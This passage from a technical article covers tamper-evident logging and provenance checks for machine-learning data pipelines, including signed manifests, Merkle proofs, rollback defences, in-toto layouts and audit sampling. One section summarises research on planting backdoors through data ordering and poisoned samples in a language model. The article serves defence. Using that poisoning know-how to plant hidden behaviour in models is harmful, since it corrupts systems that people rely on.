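After each entry, the machine overwrites the old combined code and erases both the key and the entry's own code. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only C(1000), the combined code for all 1,000 entries. To present the first 960 entries as the full log, the intruder would need C(960), which has been overwritten and can't be recomputed without the erased keys. The intruder must therefore either leave the old entries alone or delete the entire log.

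The machine registers an opening entry with the trusted server, so an intruder can't delete the whole log and pretend it never existed. When logging ends normally, the machine adds a closing entry and erases its last key. If a log that should have finished has no closing entry, something interrupted the logging.

An ordinary crash can leave a collector's output without an end marker, and an attacker can exploit this. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) builds on the discovery, two years earlier, that an intruder could alter a log and then crash the machine to make the result look like a normal failure. The paper considers an intruder who also watches the log file as it grows and tries to return the machine to an earlier state. It shows that a defence against this intruder needs a small amount of protected memory. A pipeline operator who finds output without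 an end marker should therefore treat it as incomplete, whatever the cause.

### The trade-off between storage, robustness and truncation

A single code for the whole log takes almost no space, but if a failing disk flips one bit in entry 3 of a 1,000-entry log, verification fails for every entry. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, object that such a failure does not show which entry caused it.

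Keeping a signature for each entry would locate the damage, but it takes more storage and can again let an attacker truncate the log undetected. As Ma and Tsudik point out, anybody can combine signatures. An attacker with the separate signatures for the first 960 entries could combine them into a valid signature for a 960-entry log. Ma and Tsudik had to extend their schemes to prevent this, and according to Yavuz and colleagues the extension doubled the work of signing and verification.

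*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a compromise between two earlier systems. One tags every log entry, which adds 5% to storage and 40% to running time according to the paper, and the other keeps only one combined tag. Nitro keeps a combined tag in memory and occasionally writes a copy into the log, so a verifier can narrow down where tampering happened. It encrypts these copies because an attacker who could read them could delete the recent entries and put an old copy back as the current tag.

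The public-key versions of these schemes have a poor security record. Ma and Tsudik timed three of them on a laptop, at about 5.6, 11.7 and 30 milliseconds per log entry. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke the two faster ones and the scheme by Yavuz and colleagues. The broken schemes all had security proofs, and Hartung identified the errors in those proofs. Hartung did not attack the slowest of the three that Ma and Tsudik timed, which would have taken that laptop 30 seconds for 1,000 shards but about three and a half days for 10,000,000 records.

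A finished dataset largely avoids the trade-off. The collector writes the manifest after the last shard, so one signature covers 1,000 separate digests, and the filter can use this small list to identify missing or damaged shards. Log schemes are more useful when an intruder might take over the collector during the crawl, because the shards already written are unprotected until the collector signs the manifest.

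### Streams with no known end

Some collectors run continuously, so they never have a final total to sign. Suppose a filter reads a crawler's records as they arrive. If the records stop at 14:00, the filter can't determine whether the crawler found nothing new, crashed, or is still working while somebody blocks its output.

The crawler can sign a stream head at regular intervals. A stream head is a short statement of the number of records so far, a digest that covers all of them, and the time. At 10,000,000 records a day, a head every ten minutes covers about 69,000 new records. The filter waits for a head before it processes the records that head covers, and raises an alarm if no head arrives on time. An attacker can still hold back records, but the filter will detect this in little more than ten minutes. When the crawl ends, the crawler marks the last head as final.

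The crawler has to sign a head even when it has no new records. Otherwise, a verifier can't distinguish a quiet period from one whose records an intruder deleted. Dörre and Ottenhues describe this flaw in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*. Journald, a logging program that almost all modern Linux distributions install, can seal its logs cryptographically, using a new key for each interval of, for example, 15 minutes. But it added no seal for an interval without messages, so intruders could cut off the end of a log, resume logging and pass verification.

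Dörre and Ottenhues propose sealing every interval, including empty ones, and marking the last seal in each interval as final. Without the final mark, an attacker could still remove the later part of an interval that contains several seals undetected. They reported the problem in January 2023, and the maintainers adopted a weaker version of the fix in systemd 255, released that December. This version generally detects truncation, but can miss it if journald stopped and restarted during the last full interval before a break-in. The official vulnerability entries are still labelled "disputed".

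The same study found a way to hide entries without deleting them. Journald keeps lookup tables so that it can quickly filter messages, for instance by service. The seals didn't cover these tables and the verifier didn't check them thoroughly, so an attacker could remove the reference to an entry from a table and leave the entry itself in the log. Many dataset formats have a similar index of where each record starts. If the manifest leaves out the index file, an attacker can edit the index to make a trainer skip records, and the shards will still pass every check.

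Records can also be lost before anyone signs them. Under heavy load, the other logging systems that Zhao and colleagues tested lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. A verifier would not detect such losses, because a signed count covers only the records that reached the signing program. The crawler could number records as it downloads them, before they enter any queue, so that any lost in the queue leave gaps in the numbering.

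### Checking that a stream has only grown

A filter that receives one head on Monday and another on Tuesday must also check that Tuesday's data include everything from Monday. With a hash chain, it has to process every entry between the two heads. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach replace the chain with a Merkle tree that grows as events are added, and the log's operator signs the new root each time.

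Suppose the filter has a signed root for the first three events and later receives one for seven. The operator proves that the two agree by sending five digests:

1. the digest of the pair formed by events 1 and 2
2. the digest of event 3
3. the digest of event 4
4. the digest of the pair formed by events 5 and 6
5. the digest of event 7

The filter computes the old root from the first two digests and the new root from all five. If both results match the signed roots, the first three events are the same in both versions. If the operator had removed or changed event 3 in the meantime, no set of digests would produce both roots without a hash collision.

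The proof stays small as the log grows. For growth from 4,000,000 to 7,000,000 records, it needs at most 46 digests, or about 1.5 kilobytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach compared their tree with a hash chain on a related task, proving that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million. Their tree needs a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes because the verifier has to receive an average of 40 million digests. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the signing took place elsewhere. The crawler in the example produces only about 116 records a second.

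These savings matter because the method works only if someone asks for proofs. Crosby and Wallach don't trust the log's operator at all, and note that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the events under it. The filter must therefore store the last root it verified and demand a proof for each new one. It should also compare roots with other recipients, in case the operator signs different histories for different recipients.

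### Duplicated and reordered data

Counting shards or records can miss duplication. If somebody overwrites shard 13 with a copy of shard 12, the folder still contains 1,000 shards and, if every shard has the same number of records, 10,000,000 records. If each shard is signed separately, the copy's signature also remains valid unless it covers the shard's number. The manifest reveals the copy because it ties each shard's name to a digest. A Merkle root depends on the position of each shard, so moving a shard or repeating it elsewhere changes the root.

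Duplication changes what a model learns by giving some records extra weight. The effect of order is less obvious, and the evidence for it is mixed. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, attacked training without altering any data. Their explanation starts from how a model's weights θ change over N batches, with learning rate η:

θ(N+1) ≈ θ(1) − η Σ g(j) + η² Σ Σ h(j) g(k), where the double sum runs over all pairs with k < j

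Here g(j) is the gradient for batch j, the direction in which the batch's error rises fastest, and h(j) is the matrix of that error's second derivatives. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum depends on which batches came earlier, so an attacker can steer training by choosing the order. To do this, the attacker trains a small substitute model alongside the real one and sorts the data by the substitute's error on them.

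On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, normal training reached 90.5% accuracy. Reordering whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Rearranging individual images did far more damage. Accuracy peaked at about 31% in the first pass through the data, before the attack began, then fell to little better than guessing. On a set of news articles, however, reordering whole batches made almost no difference. The attackers could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, by choosing batches of unaltered images whose combined effect imitated that of poisoned ones. When the attackers had access to the model, this worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for altered images.

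Later results suggest a smaller danger. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), a short malicious ordering at the start of training lowered accuracy modestly, and the model kept learning. Order can also matter when some of the data are already poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoor in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the extra training, and that a long run of clean data afterwards almost removed it.

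A signed manifest offers limited protection against the 2021 attack. It fixes the order of the stored shards, but a trainer normally shuffles the records after verifying them, which is when the attacker in that study interferes. The trainer can make its shuffle checkable by including the random seed, which determines the shuffled order, in its own signed checkpoint. An auditor can then recompute the intended order and compare it with a log of what the trainer read. If order doesn't matter, the pipeline can instead use a digest that ignores it.

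### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose the collector removes 50,000 poisoned pages from its October crawl and publishes the result as the November version. An attacker then replaces the November folder with the October one, including its manifest and checkpoint. Every signature, digest and count is correct, because the collector signed the October dataset too. Readers can also get old data by accident, as when the killed AWS Lambda jobs left them with an old table.

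If the filter's configuration specifies the exact version or, better still, the digest of that version's manifest, the October data fail immediately. But if the filter requests the latest version, whoever controls the storage can choose what it gets.

Software updates have the same problem, and The Update Framework's *Security* page describes several forms of the attack. In a rollback, the attacker delivers files older than those the recipient has already seen. In a freeze, the attacker keeps delivering the version the recipient already has, which hides any newer version. In a mix-and-match attack, the recipient gets a combination of files that never existed together, such as the November crawl with the publishers' records from September.

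Version numbers prevent rollback if the recipient remembers the highest number it has accepted. They don't prevent a freeze, because the number never goes down. For that, the signed statement needs an expiry date. The Update Framework separates the two tasks. A signed snapshot lists the current version numbers of all the metadata files that describe the downloads, and a very small timestamp file contains the snapshot's version and normally its digest. An automated process signs the timestamp again frequently, so it can have a short life. Applied to datasets, the filter's checks would be:

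1. Verify the timestamp's signature and reject it if its version is lower than the last one accepted.
2. Reject the timestamp if it has expired.
3. Fetch the snapshot and compare its digest and version with those in the timestamp.
4. Verify the snapshot's signature, and reject it if any dataset has a lower version than before or has disappeared from the list.
5. Fetch the checkpoint for the version in the snapshot and verify the data against it.

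The third step, together with the snapshot's list of versions, prevents mix-and-match attacks. The fourth also catches somebody who quietly drops a whole dataset.

An RPKI manifest contains similar information in a single file: a number that rises by one with each new manifest, the time it was issued and the time the next one is due. An authority must publish a new manifest before that time even if none of its files have changed. Otherwise a recipient couldn't tell whether the authority had nothing to report or an attacker was blocking its reports.

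Expiry dates cause problems for archived datasets, because an auditor may need to verify the October checkpoint two years later. The company can avoid this by putting the expiry date on the timestamp instead of the checkpoint. October's checkpoint then remains valid evidence of what the collector signed, but nobody can use it to show that October's data are current. A long training run similarly needs to record its start time and check every expiry date against it, as The Update Framework does for updates, so that a file that is valid at the start doesn't expire halfway through.

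A newly installed filter has no record of earlier versions, so only the expiry date protects it from a rollback. If its clock is a month slow, that protection fails too. The RPKI rules require a recipient to reject a manifest that appears to be dated in the future, although the recipient's own clock may be wrong.

An attacker who steals the signing key can also sign a statement with an enormous version number, which makes every later genuine version look like a rollback. In The Update Framework, clients recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot once the owner has replaced the keys. For RPKI, *Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Manifest Number Handling* (Harrison, Michaelson and Snijders, 2026) specifies what to do when the manifest number reaches its maximum, which the 2022 standard overlooked. The maximum is 20 bytes long, so an authority that counts up by one would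 reach it only through an error or an attack.

### When the checkpoint is missing too

The simplest attack on a signed dataset is to delete the signature. Many programs verify a signature if they find one and otherwise print a warning and continue. This is a sensible way to introduce signing gradually, but it lets an attacker who alters a shard avoid every check described so far by removing the checkpoint. The filter must therefore refuse unsigned data, and this rule must be in the filter's own configuration, where an attacker with access only to the data folder can't change it. RPKI recipients similarly treat a missing manifest as a failed download, just as they do an invalid one.

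Even a strict rule doesn't help if a pipeline step never checks for the dataset. Suppose the merge processes every folder that contains a valid checkpoint, and somebody deletes the publishers' folder. The merge finds one valid input, the filter's 8,200,000 records, and finishes without an error. To detect the deletion, it needs a list of expected inputs, which can come from the pipeline's schedule or from a signed snapshot. Ma and Tsudik's registered opening entry does this for logs, because it gives the server a record that a log should exist before the server receives any of it.

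### Detection without recovery

These checks detect missing data and often identify exactly which data are missing, but they don't recover them. The Update Framework's specification says that an attacker who controls a client's connection can always block updates, so its goal is only that the client notice. Crosby and Wallach likewise consider it impractical to stop a malicious operator from destroying records, and rely on copies kept elsewhere to keep the records available.

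Strict checks can make blocking easier, because if the filter rejects incomplete datasets, an attacker can halt the pipeline by deleting one shard out of 1,000. RPKI recipients reduce the harm by continuing to use the last complete set of files they downloaded until those files expire. A company could do the same with last month's crawl, as long as the trainer's checkpoint records which version it used. It could also train on the remaining 999 shards, but then someone should sign a new manifest for the smaller dataset so that the next node doesn't treat it as the full one.

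Signed digests make recovery easier because the filter can accept a replacement shard from any source, even an untrusted public mirror or old backup drive, as long as the shard matches the manifest. For the 89 terabytes deleted in Beijing, a manifest stored elsewhere would have given the staff an exact list of what to restore, but they would still have needed a copy of the data that the engineer couldn't delete with administrator rights.

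## Linking checkpoints across the whole processing graph

The tokeniser's checkpoint lets the trainer confirm that it received what the tokeniser wrote, but not that the tokeniser read the right data. If somebody altered the merged records in storage and the tokeniser skipped its check, it would turn the altered text into tokens and sign a valid checkpoint for them.

Each node can include in its own statement the digests of the input statements it accepted, so that later nodes can look further back. The tokeniser's statement then contains the digest of the merge's statement, which contains the digests of the statements for the merge's inputs, and so on back to the collector, forming a provenance chain. Changing an early statement changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one in the next statement, so the tokeniser's signature indirectly protects the whole history.

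Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane described an early version of this for machine learning in their 2021 paper *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted a system for authenticating published photos and videos to cover datasets, training software and models as well. Each object gets a signed description, and a derived object's description points to those of its sources. For example, a trained model points to its training and validation sets, and a fine-tuned model points to the model it started from. Despite the paper's title, the design doesn't stop a dataset's creator from signing poisoned data.

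### The merge and its two parents

The merge reads 8,200,000 records from the filter and 2,000,000 from the publishers, who in this example sign a checkpoint of their own. The main part of the merge's statement could look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "merged/manifest.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "a93f...7710" }
    }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "node": "merge",
    "records": 10200000,
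    "inputs": [
      {
        "node": "filter",
        "statement": "51b0...c2e8",
        "manifestRead": "d47a...09f1",
        "records": 8200000
      },
      {
        "node": "publishers",
        "statement": "0fe6...83ad",
        "manifestRead": "b812...5e30",
        "records": 2000000
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Each input has two digests. `statement` is the digest of the parent's signed statement, and `manifestRead` is the digest of the manifest that the merge used. The merge has to compute `manifestRead` from the file it read. If it copied the value from the filter's checkpoint, `manifestRead` would always match that checkpoint, even when the merge had read a different file.

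The `statement` digest covers the statement but not its envelope, so the company can later re-sign the filter's statement without breaking the link from the merge.

A node can only include the digest of a statement that already exists, so the links can't form a loop. If a company later collects conversations with its model and trains on them, the conversations enter the graph as a new dataset with a new statement.

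Before training, the trainer can check the whole graph in this order:

1. It verifies the tokeniser's checkpoint and hashes the tokenised shards against it.
2. It takes the digest of the merge's statement from the tokeniser's `inputs`, fetches that statement from any source and confirms that it has this digest.
3. It verifies the signature on the statement with the merge's public key.
4. It compares the manifest digest that the tokeniser recorded reading with the one that the merge signed as its output.
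5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the filter and the publishers, then for the collector, and stops at statements that have no inputs.
6. It compares the record counts. The merge's two inputs should add up to 10,200,000.

Step 3 is necessary because the tokeniser's signature on the digest of the merge's statement only shows which statement the tokeniser accepted. Without step 3, an intruder in the tokeniser could invent a merge, a filter and a collector, and link them all correctly.

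The trainer hashes only the data it is about to use. To check everything earlier, it needs only four more statements of a few kilobytes, so the check still works after the company has deleted the intermediate datasets.

Some branches of the graph will end early. The publishers, for instance, may sign their records but provide no history of how they prepared them. CoSAI places signature chaining at the second of three maturity levels and expects companies to work with suppliers that haven't reached it, so it recommends fallbacks that preserve partial verification. The trainer's own configuration should specify how far back each branch must go. Otherwise, an attacker who can get the merge to accept data without a history could claim the data came from a supplier that doesn't keep one.

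### What the links miss

Suppose an engineer mistakenly points the merge at the collector's output instead of the filter's. The merge verifies the collector's checkpoint, combines its 10,000,000 records with 2,000,000 others and signs an accurate statement. The digests match, the signatures are valid and the counts add up. The links record which steps ran but don't specify which steps are required, so these checks don't detect that the filter was skipped. The trainer then trains on 1,800,000 duplicate and spam records.

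The chain would also be valid if a colleague ran the filter on a personal workstation and signed with a genuine company key meant for other work, or if somebody ran the merge before the filter. In the second case, the filter would apply rules written for web pages to the licensed records as well, and might remove many of them.

To catch such cases, a verifier needs a signed plan to compare with the record. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, call this plan a layout. The project's owner signs it, and it lists the expected steps, the keys that may sign for each step, and rules about the files that each step may read and write. Each node signs a record of its step with the digests of the files it read and wrote. In this original design, the verifier connects the steps by comparing those file digests, and no record contains the digest of another record. In simplified notation,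 the layout's entry for the merge might be:

```
step: merge
allowed key: merge-2026
inputs:
  REQUIRE filtered/manifest.json
  REQUIRE licensed/manifest.json
  MATCH filtered/manifest.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM filter
  MATCH licensed/manifest.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM publishers
  DISALLOW *
outputs:
  CREATE merged/manifest.json
  DISALLOW *
```

The first `MATCH` rule requires the filtered manifest the merge read to have the same digest as the one the filter wrote. `DISALLOW *` then rejects any file that the earlier rules don't cover. According to in-toto's *Getting started* guide, most steps should end with this rule, because in-toto otherwise accepts any file that no rule forbids.

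The `REQUIRE` rules catch missing inputs. `MATCH` only checks that each file the merge reports is among the products of the earlier step. If somebody deleted the publishers' folder before the merge ran, the merge would report no licensed files. `MATCH` would then pass because it had nothing to compare, but `REQUIRE` would fail.

The verifier first checks the owner's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date, then loads the nodes' public keys from the layout. For each step, it discards any record without a valid signature from an allowed key, and stops if too few records remain. It then applies the file rules across all the steps. Finally, it runs any inspections, which are extra commands the owner has specified, such as unpacking an archive to compare its contents with an earlier step's output. The inspections come last so that the verifier doesn't run a command on a file from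 an unauthorised source.

In the first case above, verification fails because the filter's record is missing. If an attacker fills the gap with last month's record, the file rules fail because the merge didn't read the output listed in that record. The workstation's record fails because its key isn't on the list for the filter. If somebody swaps the merge and the filter, verification fails because the filter's input doesn't match the collector's output.

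#### Stolen keys and expired plans

An attacker who steals the filter's key can forge the record for that step and pass on altered data, but can't sign for other steps. The owner can make this harder by requiring matching records from several signers. Debian, a Linux distribution, does this by having independent organisations rebuild its packages and confirm that they get identical results. Stealing the owner's key is much worse, since the thief can write a new plan. Torres-Arias and colleagues therefore advise keeping that key offline, which is practical because the owner rarely needs it.

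The monitoring company Datadog uses a layout for plug-ins that its customers install. A developer signs the source code with a hardware key, one automated step builds the package, and a separate step signs it. An inspection on the customer's machine then unpacks the package and compares its source files with those the developer signed. An intruder in the build system therefore can't add code that no developer released. Torres-Arias and colleagues reviewed 30 attacks on software supply chains between 2010 and early 2019, and estimated that deployments like this one could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. The estimate depends on their assumptions about which keys each attacker would have obtained, and it covers software rather than datasets.

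A layout's owner can specify the command that a step should run, but in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* explains that running a different command generally produces only a warning. The layout in that example expires after four months, so a later audit would need a newly signed layout.

A more serious limitation is that in-toto's recording tool includes only the files the operator names. If the merge also read a third dataset that the operator left out, the record would still satisfy every rule in the layout. The verifier would need independent evidence of what the merge read.

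### Atlas

Atlas is a design from Intel's research labs that tries to provide this evidence when an outside company runs the pipeline. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, divide the parties into those that verifiers can trust and those that may cheat:

| Party | What it does | Does Atlas assume it is honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact producer | Creates datasets or models | No |
| Machine learning service provider | Runs the pipeline on its own computers | No |
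| Hub | Stores and distributes datasets and models | No |
| Transparency service | Keeps the log of signed records | Yes |
| Verifier | Checks the records against its expectations | Yes |
| Model user | Uses the model or builds on it | Yes |

In this threat model, the attacker wants to get a legitimate signature on a tampered dataset or model. A service provider might poison the data while cleaning them, or a hub might deliver a dataset with another dataset's signature. A producer might hide one of its sources to avoid a regulation. These parties may also work together. Atlas doesn't address physical attacks on the hardware, attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, or attempts to shut the service down. It also assumes the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws and participants manage their keys properly.

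If a provider runs the merge, an Atlas program on the provider's machines first hashes every input and has the verification service check it. The merge then runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that can produce signed evidence of which code it is running. The Atlas program monitors the run, hashes the output, and signs a transformation statement. This statement contains the digests of the inputs and outputs, details of the system, and the digests of the transformation statements for all inputs that passed verification. The signing key comes from the trusted execution environment, so the provider's staff can't write a false statement by hand.

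Atlas sends these statements to a transparency log, an append-only record that others can audit. The log is a growing Merkle tree of the kind that Crosby and Wallach proposed. It can also use a separate tree for each pipeline or each cycle of retraining, and include the root of the earlier tree in the root of the next. One way to do this, with T(k) for the root of the statements from month k alone and H for the hash function, is:

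R(k) = H(T(k) ‖ R(k−1))

A verifier who has November's root, R, can check a statement from October with a short proof in October's tree and one step from October's root to November's. Without separate trees, the statements from every pipeline would go into a single tree that keeps growing. The operator can choose how many trees to keep based on who needs access to which records.

When the tokeniser later requests the merged dataset, verification takes place in three stages:

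1. The service checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the dataset has the digest that the log lists as correct.
2. It checks the hardware evidence that the expected system carried out the expected operations.
3. It follows the provenance chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

The first stage depends on where the correct digest comes from. For a well-known public dataset, the log could hold a digest that many people have confirmed. But nobody knows the digest of a new merged dataset until the merge has run, so the log can only hold the digest from that run. In that case the first stage detects only later changes, and the second stage has to check whether the merge ran as planned.

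Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and tried it while fine-tuning two existing language models, a process that involves much less collecting, filtering and merging than the example pipeline. They support their security claims with a written threat analysis. To simplify implementation, the prototype runs its verification service in the same helper program that runs beside the pipeline and collects the records. A provider could therefore interfere with verification more easily than the threat model allows, and a real deployment would need to move the service to a machine that the provider doesn't control.

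Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) set a higher standard in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*. They want cryptographic proof that each process was carried out honestly and that its inputs were the previous process's outputs. They knew of no complete pipeline that achieved this. One gap was the stage that turns raw data into a training set, which in the example pipeline includes the filter, the merge and the tokeniser.

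### Noticing data that nobody used

Tracing a provenance chain backwards from a model reveals only the data used to produce it. Suppose the filter writes one batch an hour and the merge leaves out the 14:00 batch. No later statement contains that batch's digest, so the trainer never comes across it. A verifier can detect the loss only by tracing forwards from the data that entered the pipeline.

An older system, *StreamBox-TZ* (Park, Zhai and colleagues, 2018), does this for sensor readings. A small computer, called a gateway, collects readings from devices such as smart power plugs, summarises them and sends the results to a cloud server. The paper assumes that the sensors and the server are trustworthy, but that an attacker controls the gateway's operating system and all its ordinary applications.

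The readings stay inside TrustZone, the trusted execution environment on ARM processors, where 23 basic operations such as sorting and adding also run. A scheduler outside TrustZone selects the next operation and the batch of readings to run it on. It refers to the batches by random 64-bit numbers, so it can't read or change them. An attacker who controls the scheduler can still skip a batch, delay it or send it to the wrong operation.

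The trusted part therefore writes an audit record each time a batch arrives, goes through an operation or leaves. The server uses its own copy of the declared pipeline to work out which records should follow from the arrival records, then compares these with the ones it received, ignoring the times. This replay is fast because it handles only the batches' labels and doesn't repeat the calculations, so it relies on the trusted operations to compute correctly.

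The paper gives an example in which the pipeline groups readings into time windows and adds up each window. The table simplifies its records and renames the batches:

| Time | Audit record |
|---|---|
| 1 | Batch A arrives |
| 5 | The part of A that belongs to window 0 becomes batch B |
| 10 | Sorting B produces batch C |
| 15 | A watermark arrives, a signal that window 0 is complete |
| 25 | Adding up C produces result D |
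| 28 | The part of A that belongs to window 1 becomes batch E |
| 30 | Result D leaves the gateway |

The server can follow window 0 from arrival to result and confirm that it went through the right operations in the right order. It also calculates the delay from the watermark to the result, which is 15 time units. Batch E has not gone through sorting or adding. This isn't a fault yet, because more readings for window 1 may still arrive. But if a later watermark completes window 1 and E remains unprocessed, the server rejects the results.

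The server can thus use watermarks to decide when to treat data as missing rather than late. Park and colleagues argue that tracing results back to their sources isn't enough for a stream, because it can't establish that the pipeline processed everything that arrived.

The same method could work for the example pipeline if the plan specified where each batch should go and when each dataset was complete. The pipeline would also need a trustworthy list of arrivals. StreamBox-TZ has one because the hardware delivers readings straight to the trusted part, where the operating system can't intercept them. A web crawler normally has no such path, but it can number records as it downloads them, which gives a weaker version of that list.

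### Finding where a fault entered

Suppose the company's new model performs badly and an engineer suspects the data. If the nodes recorded what they read as well as what they wrote, the engineer can compare the two ends of every transfer without opening a single shard. In this version of the example, the merge read a different manifest from the one that the filter wrote:

| Transfer | Digest that the sender signed | Digest that the receiver recorded |
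|---|---|---|
| Collector to filter | 7c1e...04b2 | 7c1e...04b2 |
| Filter to merge | d47a...09f1 | 6c02...b7d5 |
| Publishers to merge | b812...5e30 | b812...5e30 |
| Merge to tokeniser | a93f...7710 | a93f...7710 |
| Tokeniser to trainer | e6d8...3b94 | e6d8...3b94 |

The filter's digests don't match the merge's. If both nodes recorded them accurately, the data changed after the filter signed it and before the merge read it, most likely during the three weeks it sat on the shared disk. The merge should have stopped, but a bug like the one in Sigstore's Ruby library could have let it continue despite the failed check. If the company kept both manifests, comparing them line by line will show which shards differ.

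The two later transfers match because the outputs of the merge and the tokeniser arrived unchanged, even though they were produced from bad input. The engineer should therefore start at the sources and look for the first disagreement, meaning one with no other disagreement upstream. A graph with several branches can have more than one such disagreement. For example, the merge might have received altered files from both the filter and the publishers, and repairing only one set would leave the other in place.

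If all the digests agree, the data didn't change in storage or transfer between the signed outputs and recorded inputs, so the fault lies inside a node or before collection. The graph can't show which, but the engineer can now concentrate on the nodes, for example by rerunning the filter on the collector's data with a different processor.

Next, the engineer looks for everything the bad data reached. The engineer starts with every node that recorded reading the manifest 6c02...b7d5, then finds the statements that list those nodes' statements as inputs, and repeats this until no new ones appear. The search might find the merged dataset, the tokenised dataset, the model and two fine-tuned versions of it. Another team may have trained a spam detector on the filter's output a week earlier. If the detector's checkpoint records d47a...09f1, that team read the undamaged version and can keep its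 model. If the fault had been inside the filter, the spam detector would be on the list too.

Each statement points only to its inputs, so to find what was made from a given input, the engineer needs a collection of all the company's statements, which is one practical reason for a shared log. A team that trained a model without filing a checkpoint won't appear in the results. American and allied guidance on AI data security recommends signed, append-only ledgers for tracking changes to data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Google (2025) expects that tamper-proof, machine-readable records could automate a significant part of the response to an attack on a machine learning system.

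Atlas already does something similar on a small scale. It stores the results of earlier checks so that it doesn't have to repeat them. When a check fails, it discards only the stored results for the affected components.

The list of affected models can include unaffected ones if the statements identify only whole datasets. Suppose the filter's damaged records ended up in shards 400 to 420 of the merged dataset, and a small test model was trained on shards 1 to 100. The test model would be on the list although none of its training data was damaged. If its checkpoint also listed the shards used, the engineer could take it off the list without retraining it.

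## When a step is meant to change the data

The merge can check transit integrity by hashing the filter's shards and confirming that it received exactly what the filter signed. Processing integrity is a separate property, which means that the filter processed the collector's records as declared. Comparing digests can't test this, because a filter's output should differ from its input whether or not the filter works correctly, and the filter's signature is valid either way.

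Photographs have the same problem. Some cameras sign each picture under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media come from. Balan and colleagues point out that the camera's signature no longer matches once somebody crops or resizes the picture. Editing software can sign the new version, but viewers then have to trust that software, and anyone who gains control of it can sign any picture. The merge depends on the filter in the same way.

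### Counting records in and out

The cheapest check on the filter is arithmetic:

10,000,000 read = 8,200,000 kept + 1,800,000 rejected

Checking that the number of records read equals the number kept plus the number rejected works only if the three numbers come from separate counts. The number read should come from the collector's checkpoint. The filter should also write every rejected record, or at least its digest and the reason for rejection, to a signed list. If the filter calculated the number rejected by subtraction, the equation would always hold, even if records had been lost.

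With separate counts, the equation catches accidental losses. If a processor fault like the one at Facebook makes the filter skip a shard, the shard's 10,000 records are neither kept nor rejected, so the right-hand side is 9,990,000.

The equation doesn't detect swaps, because replacing 5,000 of the kept pages with 5,000 others leaves every total the same. If the filter passes pages on unchanged, comparing record digests can detect this. The digests of the kept and rejected pages, sorted together, should be identical to the sorted digests of the collector's pages. The filter then can't add, alter or lose a page undetected, but it can still put a page on the wrong list. A corrupt filter could reject every page that criticises a certain company as spam, and all 10,000,000 records would still be accounted for.

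The tokeniser changes every record, so its input and output digests never match. If the tokeniser is reversible, as many are, a checker can turn the tokens back into text and compare that text with the merge's output. A step that strips formatting or summarises pages can't be reversed, so a checker has to examine the processing itself.

### Running the step again

The most direct test is to run the filter again on the same input and compare the digests of the two outputs. The checker needs the collector's data, the same code, libraries and settings, and the same random seed. A full rerun takes as much computing time as the original. It should use a different machine, because a faulty processor may produce the same wrong output twice.

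Two honest runs can still produce different digests. If the filter uses a neural network to score pages, a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the score. A page that scores just below the threshold in one run may score just above it in the next. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of ways to check AI computations, mentions work that removes this variation so that repeated runs match exactly. A checker could instead tolerate differences close to the threshold, but an attacker could then choose which pages in that range to keep or remove.

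If the filter keeps a random sample of news pages, whoever chooses the seed can try thousands and use the one whose sample suits them. A rerun with that seed will still confirm the result. The pipeline can prevent this by taking the seed from a public source of random numbers after the collector has signed.

#### Random audits

A checker can save time by rerunning only some of the shards. If k of N shards are wrong and the checker reruns n shards chosen at random, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is:

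P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 1,000 shards were altered, rerunning 100 shards misses all 10 about 35% of the time. If only one was altered, it is missed 90% of the time. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one altered shard, the checker would have to rerun about 370 shards if 10 were altered, or 990 if only one was.

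For the same amount of work, a checker can detect much more tampering by sampling individual records instead of whole shards. Suppose an attacker has changed how the filter treated 100 pages, all in one shard. Rerunning the filter on 100 whole shards misses this 90% of the time. Rerunning it on 1,000,000 pages chosen at random from the whole crawl misses it about once in 38,000 times, though it would still miss a single altered page 90% of the time.

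Sampling works this well only if the filter evaluates each page independently. A page in shard 417 may duplicate one in any of the other 999 shards, so the checker also needs the filter's index of pages it has already processed and a reason to trust it. Splitting the filter into two nodes, one for duplicates and one for spam, would at least make the spam decisions easy to check by sampling.

The checker must choose its sample after the filter has signed its output, because an intruder who knows the sample in advance can process those records correctly and alter the rest.

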